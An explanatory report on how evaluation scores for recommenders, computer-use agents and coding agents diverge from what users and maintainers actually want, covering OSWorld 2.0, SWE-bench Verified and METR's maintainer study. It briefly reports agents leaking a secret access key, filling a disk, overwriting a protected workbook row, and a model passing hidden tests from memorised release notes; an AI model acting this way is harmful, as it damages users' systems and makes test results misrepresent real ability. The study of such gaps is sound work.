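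Developers score recommenders on how accurately they predict people's recorded ratings, clicks or purchases. A higher score means better service only if people respond better to the more accurate system's suggestions and what they respond to is what they would want on reflection.

### Predicting ratings and ranking films

A traditional score for recommenders is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE):

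RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Lower scores are better, and squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones. In the example below, two systems try to predict the ratings a person would give five films.

| Film | Actual rating | System A predicts | System B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Comedy | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Western | 3 | 2 | 4.9 |
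| Musical | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Horror film | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **RMSE** | | **1.00** | **0.85** |

System B has the better RMSE, but its top recommendation would be the western, which this person would give only three stars. System A underrates every film by one star but puts them in the right order, so the error makes no difference to someone who sees only the list. System B's RMSE also benefits from its perfect predictions for the musical and the horror film, which neither system would recommend.

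Ranking metrics score the order instead. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the item that the person chose. If the person watched the thriller, System A scores 1 and System B, which put it second, scores 0.5. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the value of the items in a list, with less weight for those further down, and divides the total by the total for the ideal order.

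The two kinds of score can conflict. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, scored 800 versions of a recommender for a Czech travel agency and tried twelve of them on customers. Of those twelve, the version with the smallest rating error had the worst average reciprocal rank, 0.01, compared with 0.15 for the best. A rating was 1 for a tour the customer viewed and 0 for every other tour, so a system could keep its error small by predicting a low number for almost everything.

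### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its members' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Netflix wanted better recommendations. It chose root mean squared error (RMSE) as a proxy because that was easier to measure, as Amatriain explains in *Big & Personal* (2013), an account from inside the company.

After a year, one team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix's engineers selected the two best algorithms, which had RMSEs of 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 in a simple blend. The engineers adapted them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to update as members rated more films. Both algorithms were still in use in 2013.

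Two years later, a blend of hundreds of models won the full prize. Netflix tried some of the blend's new methods but decided the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved on from predicting ratings to personalising the whole home page. A basic version of its new ranking used a weighted sum of a film's popularity and its predicted rating, with the weights learned from what members had played. Adding other information improved the ranking much further.

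Netflix's decision not to use the winning blend is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter to users. Netflix did use the early gains, and Amatriain describes no live test in which the final blend disappointed members. The decision is better evidence that accuracy gets harder to improve as it rises. People's ratings are inconsistent, which limits how well any system can predict them, and Amatriain notes that the prize target was fairly close to that limit.

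### From recorded choices to live tests

Netflix makes most product decisions with *A/B tests*, in which it randomly assigns members to different versions of the service and compares what they do, usually over two to six months. To save time, its engineers first discard weak candidate algorithms with open-loop tests, which recommender researchers call offline tests. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes one such test. Each candidate ranks the catalogue for a sample of members without using any data from the last two days, and scores well if the videos those members played in those two days are near the top.

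Members chose those videos from what the old system showed them, so a candidate gets no credit for recommending something better that the old system didn't show, just as a phone agent gets none for a good tap that isn't in the recording. This disadvantage grows the more a candidate differs from the old system. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that open-loop scores didn't predict A/B results as well as they would have liked, although Netflix still relied on them to decide what to test.

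More powerful models made the problem worse at Netflix. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the company adopted deep learning, some large gains in open-loop tests disappeared in live tests, and a few candidate models did worse than the system they were meant to replace. One proposed explanation is that the models learned to predict short-term behaviour such as plays, while Netflix wanted long-term satisfaction. A simple model may do reasonably well on both, but a powerful one can fit short-term behaviour so closely that it does worse on long-term satisfaction. Deep learning eventually brought Netflix large gains in both open-loop and live tests, after the engineers had revised their metrics as well as their models.

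Other companies and researchers have had similar trouble. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews studies that compared the same algorithms in open-loop tests and with real people. It cites eight in which the algorithm that was most accurate in open-loop tests neither did best in live use nor seemed most accurate to users, and three in which open-loop results predicted results with real people well. Expecting an open-loop test to identify the best algorithm is a demanding standard, because the test could rank most algorithms correctly and still miss the winner, especially if the leaders are close.

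Data scientists at the travel site Booking.com drew a similar lesson from about 150 machine learning applications for its customers, described in Adrian Colyer's blog post *150 successful machine learning models* (2019). A model's performance did not correlate strongly with business results, according to *#10 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, another digest of their work. *Paper Summary* reports that they call open-loop performance "just a health check". Such a check can reveal a broken model but is little help in choosing between two that work.

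Accuracy is also only one influence on what people click. Jannach and Jugovac describe a news site where a more sophisticated algorithm raised the click rate by 35%, while moving and resizing the recommendation box raised it by 100%. On the same site, randomly chosen stories got more clicks than the most popular stories, perhaps because readers had already found the popular ones elsewhere on the page.

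In the travel agency test, the relationship between ranking scores and clicks varied with how many tours a customer had viewed. Among customers who had viewed up to five tours, versions with better ranking scores tended to get more clicks. The relationship weakened for customers who had viewed 6 to 15 and reversed for those who had viewed more. Peska and Vojtas suggest that the most active customers had already seen the obvious choices and needed something new.

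In Peska and Vojtas's test of tour recommenders, two versions had almost the same ranking scores, with average reciprocal ranks of 0.14 and 0.15. But newer customers clicked on 0.56% of one version's suggestions and 1.12% of the other's, the lowest and highest click rates in the test. Peska and Vojtas suspect that the version with the lower rate suggested too few tours that the customer had already viewed. The whole test produced only 928 clicks, so smaller differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

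### Where open-loop scores did predict live results

Some evidence is positive. Peska and Vojtas mention a 2017 job recommendation competition in which most teams that had done well on recorded data also did well with real users.

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested eleven recommenders in six simulated worlds, most of them with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. Each recommender learned from initial ratings, made suggestions, and retrained on the simulated users' ratings of those suggestions. In all six worlds, both RMSE and nDCG predicted which recommenders would earn higher ratings. Beyond a certain point, however, gains in nDCG brought only small gains in ratings.

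The simulations also produced exceptions. The algorithm LLORMA had a worse RMSE than two others but performed just as well, because it still identified the items users would rate highly. AutoRec started barely better than random guessing but caught up with the best algorithms once it had data from its own recommendations. In a simulation where users came to like topics they saw often, recommending the most popular items worked much better than its nDCG suggested, because the recommendations changed users' tastes.

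The conditions behind these results probably favored open-loop scores. The initial ratings covered items chosen at random, whereas a real company's records mostly cover items that its old system showed. The eleven recommenders ranged from random guessing to one given the users' true preferences, a spread that makes a correlation easier to find. Developers usually choose between systems that are much more alike. Jannach and Jugovac point out that published field tests rarely compare close variants, so there is little evidence on whether the small accuracy gains common in academic papers help anyone.

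Pinterest, a site where people save images to personal collections, compared its open-loop scores with A/B results for several past changes to one system. Liu, Rogers and colleagues (2017) report the comparison in *Related Pins at Pinterest*. The scores predicted extremely well whether people would enlarge an image or click through to its source, but they predicted saves poorly, and saves were what Pinterest was trying to increase. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A developer could have confirmed that the scores predicted enlargements and click-throughs in live use and still have been misled about saves.

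Pinterest's engineers trained a new ranking model on recent records, but it could not beat the model already in use. They suspected this was because the records contained mostly images that the existing model had ranked highly. They then began to answer a small share of requests with unranked, randomly chosen candidates, and models trained on users' responses to these did better.

### When people click more but get less

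Predicting clicks perfectly would not show that a recommender serves its users. Jannach and Jugovac describe a test in which a bug made the results of Microsoft's Bing search engine much worse. Queries per person rose sharply because people had to keep searching to find what they wanted, so the bug would have counted as an improvement if judged by activity alone.

A new method for Google News raised clicks on the recommended stories by about 30% among relatively active users, but those clicks came from other parts of the page, and the total didn't rise. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that many changes at Netflix lead members to use one feature more without watching more overall. Others increase total viewing but have no visible effect on *retention*, the share of members who keep their subscription.

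Netflix treats retention as its best measure of the value members get, because they can easily cancel. However, a test may miss a real effect on retention if it includes too few people. If half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people per version to detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point. It therefore also judges new versions by viewing time, which is quicker to measure and which it has found to be strongly correlated with retention.

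Few researchers have asked users whether recommendations satisfy them. In 2019 Jannach and Jugovac could not find any published study that used satisfaction surveys to assess a recommender in live use. Milli, Carroll and colleagues later ran such a survey on Twitter, now X, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter ranked tweets by predicting *engagement*, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it.

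The study included 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

Participants preferred the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred those from the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. The ranking also selected angrier tweets, especially about politics, and left participants feeling worse about their political opponents. The tweets it chose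 made people feel slightly happier as well as angrier.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling through a feed. The study also compared engagement ranking with no ranking, rather than a more accurate engagement ranking with a less accurate one, so it can't show whether users would gain or lose if Twitter predicted their engagement more accurately.

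### Crisps, salad and session length

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to examine whether more accurate recommendations serve users better. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been unable to stop eating them and hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

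In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Four numbers determine what happens as the user goes through a series of posts or videos:

- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item whatever the reflective side wants.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested. After that, items are worth nothing to it.
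- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.

The average results of a visit are then:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user sees while still interested, and the second part covers the items the user sees after wanting to stop. If the net value would be negative, the user's reflective side decides not to visit at all.

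The table below uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | Average session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 items | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.929, p = 0) | 14 items | 7 |
| Harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 items | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 0.9, p = 0.833) | 15 items | 0 |

Two different changes each raise the average session from 10 items to 14. One makes users better off and the other removes most of the value they got from visiting, but a platform that measures only session length can't distinguish them. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop consuming, sessions grow until the user's net value reaches zero, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when this is the only change, the longest sessions always occur at the point where the user gains nothing.

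Real content may change in several ways at once. If items that are harder to stop watching are also more enjoyable, session length and net value can rise together at first, but net value can then fall as sessions keep getting longer. The platform can't tell from session length alone whether more engagement is good or bad for users.

The model doesn't estimate how much real browsing is impulsive, so it can't show how common the harmful case is. It also assumes the reflective side's preferences are the person's true ones. But it suggests why retention might be a better guide than session length, because only the reflective side decides whether to come back in the model. A drop in return visits is still a late warning, since the user in the table keeps returning even when the value of a visit has fallen from 5 to 1.

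### Asking people what they want

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, a platform could rank items by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets that each participant valued most from the twenty or so they had judged. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this selection contained less anger and less partisan content, and it made readers happier.

It also removed many tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People asked to choose their own feeds might therefore see fewer opposing views and about as many attacks on the people who hold them. The small pool of tweets may have contributed, since Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. Readers might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more to choose from.

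People can also be wrong about what will suit them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that Netflix customers ask for as much choice as possible and thorough search tools, but that a few appealing options work better. In their example of two lists of shows similar to *House of Cards*, people tend to think the list that includes the original British series is better because it looks more relevant. In A/B tests, a list that gave more weight to popular shows did better.

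That example is less decisive than it looks, because Netflix judges its A/B tests by viewing time and retention. If people sometimes watch more than they would like, longer viewing doesn't prove that they were wrong about which list was better. Retention would be stronger evidence, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt don't say whether the popular list improved it.

Most users never answer surveys, so platforms have far more clicks than opinions to learn from. Jannach and Jugovac add that people may rate an item highly because they are trying to be fair, even if they don't want another like it.

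Milli and colleagues also tested a rule that, when a participant rated several tweets equally, favoured those without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, although the researchers, not the users, had decided that less hostility was better.

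## Why do agents complete most of the steps but few of the tasks?

Unlike a recommender, an agent that files an expense claim or plans a trip finishes a job that a tester can inspect. The tester can count the agent's correct actions, count the requirements it met, or check whether it met all of them. These scores can differ widely for the same agent, partly because of the agent's weaknesses and partly because of the test's rules.

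### Two-thirds of the clicks, a tenth of the tasks

Ye and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on recorded web sessions. Given correct transcripts, it clicked in the right place at 66.4% of the steps but completed only 10.3% of the tasks. Tasks have about 18 instructions on average, and if errors were independent, the agent would get through fewer than one in a thousand tasks of that length without an error. It did better than that, probably because some tasks are short and errors cluster. In the tasks it failed, it followed an average of only 13% of the instructions before its first error, so most of its correct clicks came after the task had already failed.

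Open-loop scoring accounts for part of the gap, because a single wrong click fails the task. In the original sessions, people were instructing a human assistant and could have spoken up if they saw the wrong page open. Annotators marked several places to click when an instruction allowed more than one, but when an instruction takes several clicks, the agent must still follow the recorded screens. The 10.3% may therefore understate how often a live user would get what they wanted, although a live agent would also have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

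Ye and colleagues also retrained the part of the agent that finds the place to click, using other participants' recordings.

| Agent | Steps right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o with retrained clicking | 71.0% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | 67.9% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.4% | 12.1% |

Retraining raised GPT-4o's step accuracy by 4.6 points but didn't raise its task completion rate. OpenAI's o1 got more steps right than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but completed 6 tasks to Claude's 13, though the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance.

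### Tasks that take people an hour or more

Those models all date from early 2025 or earlier. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the live desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but a typical task takes a person only about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a guide to an old web portal, find the right amounts among the receipts, match them to bank charges and recover the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and the agent should ask the user about inconsistent evidence. Automatic checks then compare the final state of the files and websites, however the agent reached it, with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

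The checkpoints carry weights, so each task gets a score between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, gives the formulas for the benchmark's two overall results:

partial score = average of the task scores

completion rate = share of tasks with a score of exactly 1

A completed task adds full marks to the average, so the two results together also reveal how well an agent did on the tasks it left unfinished:

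average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate)

The table applies this to five of the first runs, each limited to 500 steps. "Batched" means the agent could take several actions before looking at the screen again.

| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
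| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% |

The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it left unfinished, it earned less than half of the credit on average, so most of its failures were probably not small slips on nearly finished work. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks, scored zero on 19%, and averaged about 54% on the remaining 68%.

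Longer tasks were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that *OSWorld 2.0* compares by task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest partial score (77.9%) and completion rate (41.7%) on Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results. Anthropic reported these figures after changing some of the tasks and the grading, which may have raised them. Its release table, as reproduced by the website Tabbit, gives the older Claude Opus 5 a completion rate of 39.6%, whereas Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, measured 31.4% for the same model. Excluding Anthropic's own runs, the highest completion rate on Steel.dev was 32.0%, for Meta's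 Muse Spark 1.3.

The gap between partial score and completion rate has not closed, at 36 points for Fable 5.1 and 34 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 gets further than Opus 4.8 before it fails, averaging about 62% on the tasks it doesn't finish.

### What the unfinished tasks lacked

*OSWorld 2.0* examined the agents' runs and concluded that the agents could operate programs and write code well enough, but that their main trouble was keeping track of the task. Some failed to follow explicit instructions about file formats or names. Others submitted a student visa application without the required financial evidence when they could have asked the user for it.

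In a purchase-order task, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook while chat messages change the rules, the budget and the choice of vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one approval.

Agents also skipped the final check. On the expense claim, an agent read the account code rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the form, but the claim could still contain wrong fields or lack supporting documents. Every model tested spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

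Checking more often would help only if agents could see what had changed. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) gave eight models sets of three screenshots from recordings of office work and asked them to put each set in order. The best model ordered 65.1% of the sets correctly. Some changes are barely visible. For example, a saved file may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar. Because the test used recordings, it can't show how many live failures come from misread screens.

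Web agents sometimes did a lot of research but never produced what the user had asked for. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 web tasks, based mostly on people's real browsing histories. Each task has about six requirements, and an AI judge used the screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent had met each one. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements on average but completed 44.5% of the tasks.

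One task was to plan a birthday weekend in New York. Opus 4.6 spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing one hotel group's rates for every weekend in May. It also found the list of Yankees home games, but never opened the pages for individual games to note their prices and venues. It ran out of steps without writing the trip plan. Someone scoring the actions one at a time might have approved of most of them, because comparing hotel rates is a sensible way to begin, but the agent kept doing it for too long.

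GPT-5.4 more often failed by stopping early. In four of the seven runs that scored zero, it wrote a detailed, correct plan of which pages to visit, then ended the task after a few steps.

If agents fail because they lose track of requirements and don't check their work, a system that tracks requirements and checks work for them should complete more tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system from three copies of the same model. A manager keeps the list of requirements and assigns one piece of work at a time to an executor. An auditor then inspects the result but isn't allowed to change anything. The manager can mark a requirement as done only after this inspection.

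On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix desktop programs with the command line, this raised the completion rate of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model went from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. The OSWorld 2.0 comparison is less clean because the new system had separate tools for the screen and the command line, and the earlier result came from a different setup. Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of the tasks. Each comparison used the same model before and after, so much of what these agents lacked was probably organisation rather than skill at individual steps.

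### When the step limit ends the run

Some agents fail because they reach the tester's step limit before they finish. Jang and colleagues at first allowed 100 steps per task, and Opus 4.6 reached that limit in 39% of its runs. When they allowed 200 steps, its completion rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, the rate rose from about 10% to 64.5%. The limit therefore caused much of the gap between requirements met and tasks completed at 100 steps.

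The extra steps didn't help Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, which completed one of those 76 tasks at either limit. It seldom used all 200 steps, and often switched back and forth between tabs without making progress. GPT-5.5's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was also about the same with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps.

A step limit can still reflect a real constraint. A run of 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost about $2.50, and Jang and colleagues think even that is longer than a user would realistically wait. The 44.5% figure is more relevant for someone who needs an answer within half an hour, while 76.5% is closer for someone who leaves the agent running overnight. Even if every run that reached 200 steps had eventually succeeded, Opus 4.6 would have completed 86% of the tasks, so at least 14% failed for reasons other than the step limit.

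### What partial scores can show

Partial scores can distinguish between agents that complete almost no tasks. In the WeaveBench results that Ma and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3.5-397B and the far smaller Qwen3-VL-8B each completed one of the 114 tasks, but their partial scores were 32% and 9%, respectively. A developer working on either model could use the partial score to see whether a change had helped, long before the completion rate rose.

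Checking requirements separately also makes the grading more reliable. Jang and colleagues compared AI judges with people on 120 runs by Opus 4.6, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.51 when the judge gave one verdict on the whole run, and 0.85 when it assessed each requirement separately and a task passed only if it met all of them. This supports grading in parts but not giving partial credit, since the more reliable method still failed any task that missed a requirement.

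Partial scores can also help locate faults, although a list of unmet requirements doesn't always show what went wrong. An expense claim with the wrong total might come from a misread receipt or a typing error. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) therefore scores progress during the run, using more than 2,800 subgoals across about 300 desktop tasks. This can distinguish agents that make typing errors from those that click in the wrong place.

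Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which checks only the final result. An agent would normally complete a larger share of subgoals than of tasks. One possible explanation is that it reached some correct results by routes the subgoals didn't cover, so the lower score would partly reflect good work that wasn't counted.

### When the two scores disagree

In the first OSWorld 2.0 results, partial scores and completion rates rank the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 across all nine runs. Most of that agreement comes from the large gap between strong and weak agents. Four runs had nearly identical partial scores, between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their completion rates ranged from 13.0% to 18.5%.

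The two scores also moved in opposite directions when a single model's setup changed. When Opus 4.7 could batch its actions, its completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score slipped from 49.1% to 48.9%. Steel.dev reports that with more reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the model completed nine tasks instead of ten. A developer could therefore make different decisions depending on the score, although differences of one to five tasks could easily be chance and don't show that either change helped or hurt completion.

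A made-up example shows why neither score is always the right one. Two agents each plan ten trips with four equally weighted requirements: flights on the right dates, a hotel in the right city, a total within budget and a written itinerary. Agent A meets three of the four on every trip. Agent B plans five trips perfectly and gives up on the other five without booking anything. Planning a trip from scratch takes the user an hour.

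| | Partial score | Trips completed | User's work if each of A's faults takes 10 minutes to fix | User's work if each takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 75% | 0% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |

The agent with the higher partial score is more useful if a fault takes less than half an hour to fix, and the one with the higher completion rate is more useful if it takes longer. A missing itinerary probably takes ten minutes to fix. Non-refundable flights on the wrong dates could leave the user worse off than if the agent had done nothing, and the user first has to notice the mistake.

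Weights solve only part of this problem. A tester can make the flights count more than the itinerary, but a weighted sum still gives credit for a hotel booked on the wrong dates. Multiplying the scores for essential requirements, as the NAVSIM driving test does, would avoid that.

Both scores may leave out damage outside the task. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested and exposed a secret access key in one of the project's files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately from its main scores.

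Completion rates also have a weakness because they depend on how many things the tester checks. An agent that passes each of 27 independent checkpoints 98% of the time would complete only 58% of its tasks. Adding a few trivial checkpoints would lower that figure without making the agent less useful, and one faulty check can cause good work to be marked as a failure.

People who publish results use different scores. Steel.dev ranks OSWorld 2.0 agents by partial score because it separates them better. The research group Epoch AI charts the completion rate and keeps the partial score in its data file. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks (82 of 108, according to *RSIAgent*), but a reader might take it for the share of tasks completed. No agent on the tracker has a published completion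 rate above 41.7%.

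## When does a passed test still miss what the user wanted?

Whoever writes the final check used to calculate a completion rate has to decide in advance what a good result looks like. An agent may therefore pass with work the user would reject, or fail with work the user would have been happy with.

Programmers can measure this because they already have a second, stricter check. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project as a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people who look after the project, reads it and either asks for changes or *merges* it into the project's code.

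### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and writes a patch, a set of code edits. Hidden unit tests then check whether the patch solves the problem and whether the rest of the program still works.

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

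The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, which suggests that many of the refusals were about details. Reviewers this strict will also turn down some good work by agents, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate for the model / acceptance rate for human patches

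If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower than the test score, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged their patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment.

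The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human patches, the true rate at which maintainers accept human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 29 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted about 40% of human patches. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

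Some features of the study favoured the human patches, since a maintainer might have recognised a change that the project had merged long ago. Other features favoured the agents, since METR removed their leftover debugging files and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and they found a good patch for only one. METR did not choose these patches at random, so the tests may have wrongly failed a larger share of patches overall, in which case the real gap is smaller.

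### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Someone who reported a bug may be happy with an ugly patch that fixes it, while the maintainer, who has to keep the code working for years, may not be. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches had passed the tests and were only badly written. That could be a large improvement for the person with the bug, even though it barely changed the acceptance rate. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

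Fussiness about the last details doesn't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, accepting any patch the maintainer considered at least 80% ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt each, while a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But the study shows that a test score can greatly exaggerate what an agent delivers unaided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of satisfying maintainers only on problems that take about 8 minutes. Both figures are rough because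 few of the problems take a person very long.

The evidence that test scores are rising faster than acceptance is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR left out GPT-5, the only model that had not led the field at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

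*Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that a flat line fitted METR's acceptance rates better than a rising one, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and a flat acceptance rate can hide progress like Opus 4's.

### Newer models and a stricter standard

The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of *blockers*, faults that would stop the maintainer from merging the code. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Other solutions earn a score that also reflects style and readability.

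In June 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The share of solutions that cleared every blocker must have been at least as high as these scores, because an acceptable solution can still lose marks for style.

These results fit METR's finding but don't reproduce it. Tests and AI judges applied the maintainers' criteria, so no maintainer read the patches. Lu and colleagues also don't report how human patches scored, or how the same solutions scored on ordinary tests, which would show the size of the gap. Cognition has since released version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

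One task shows how much a maintainer's standard can differ from a user's. The agent had to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest the old way. Anyone running the program would see the same text. The solution still hit a blocker, because if a programmer later changed the function, say to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there.

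### Tests that are wrong in both directions

Maintainers in METR's study mostly found fault with work that had passed its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked at failures instead. Experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138.

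In 35.5% of the examined problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function but tested for three, so models fixed the described fault and still failed.

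These figures cover only the problems that a strong model found hard. The flawed problems among them make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. An agent that did everything right but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might therefore have scored no more than about 84%, and the leading score at the time was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but it had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%.

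Models can also meet hidden requirements because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Its solution passed, but that memory wouldn't help a user with a new problem.

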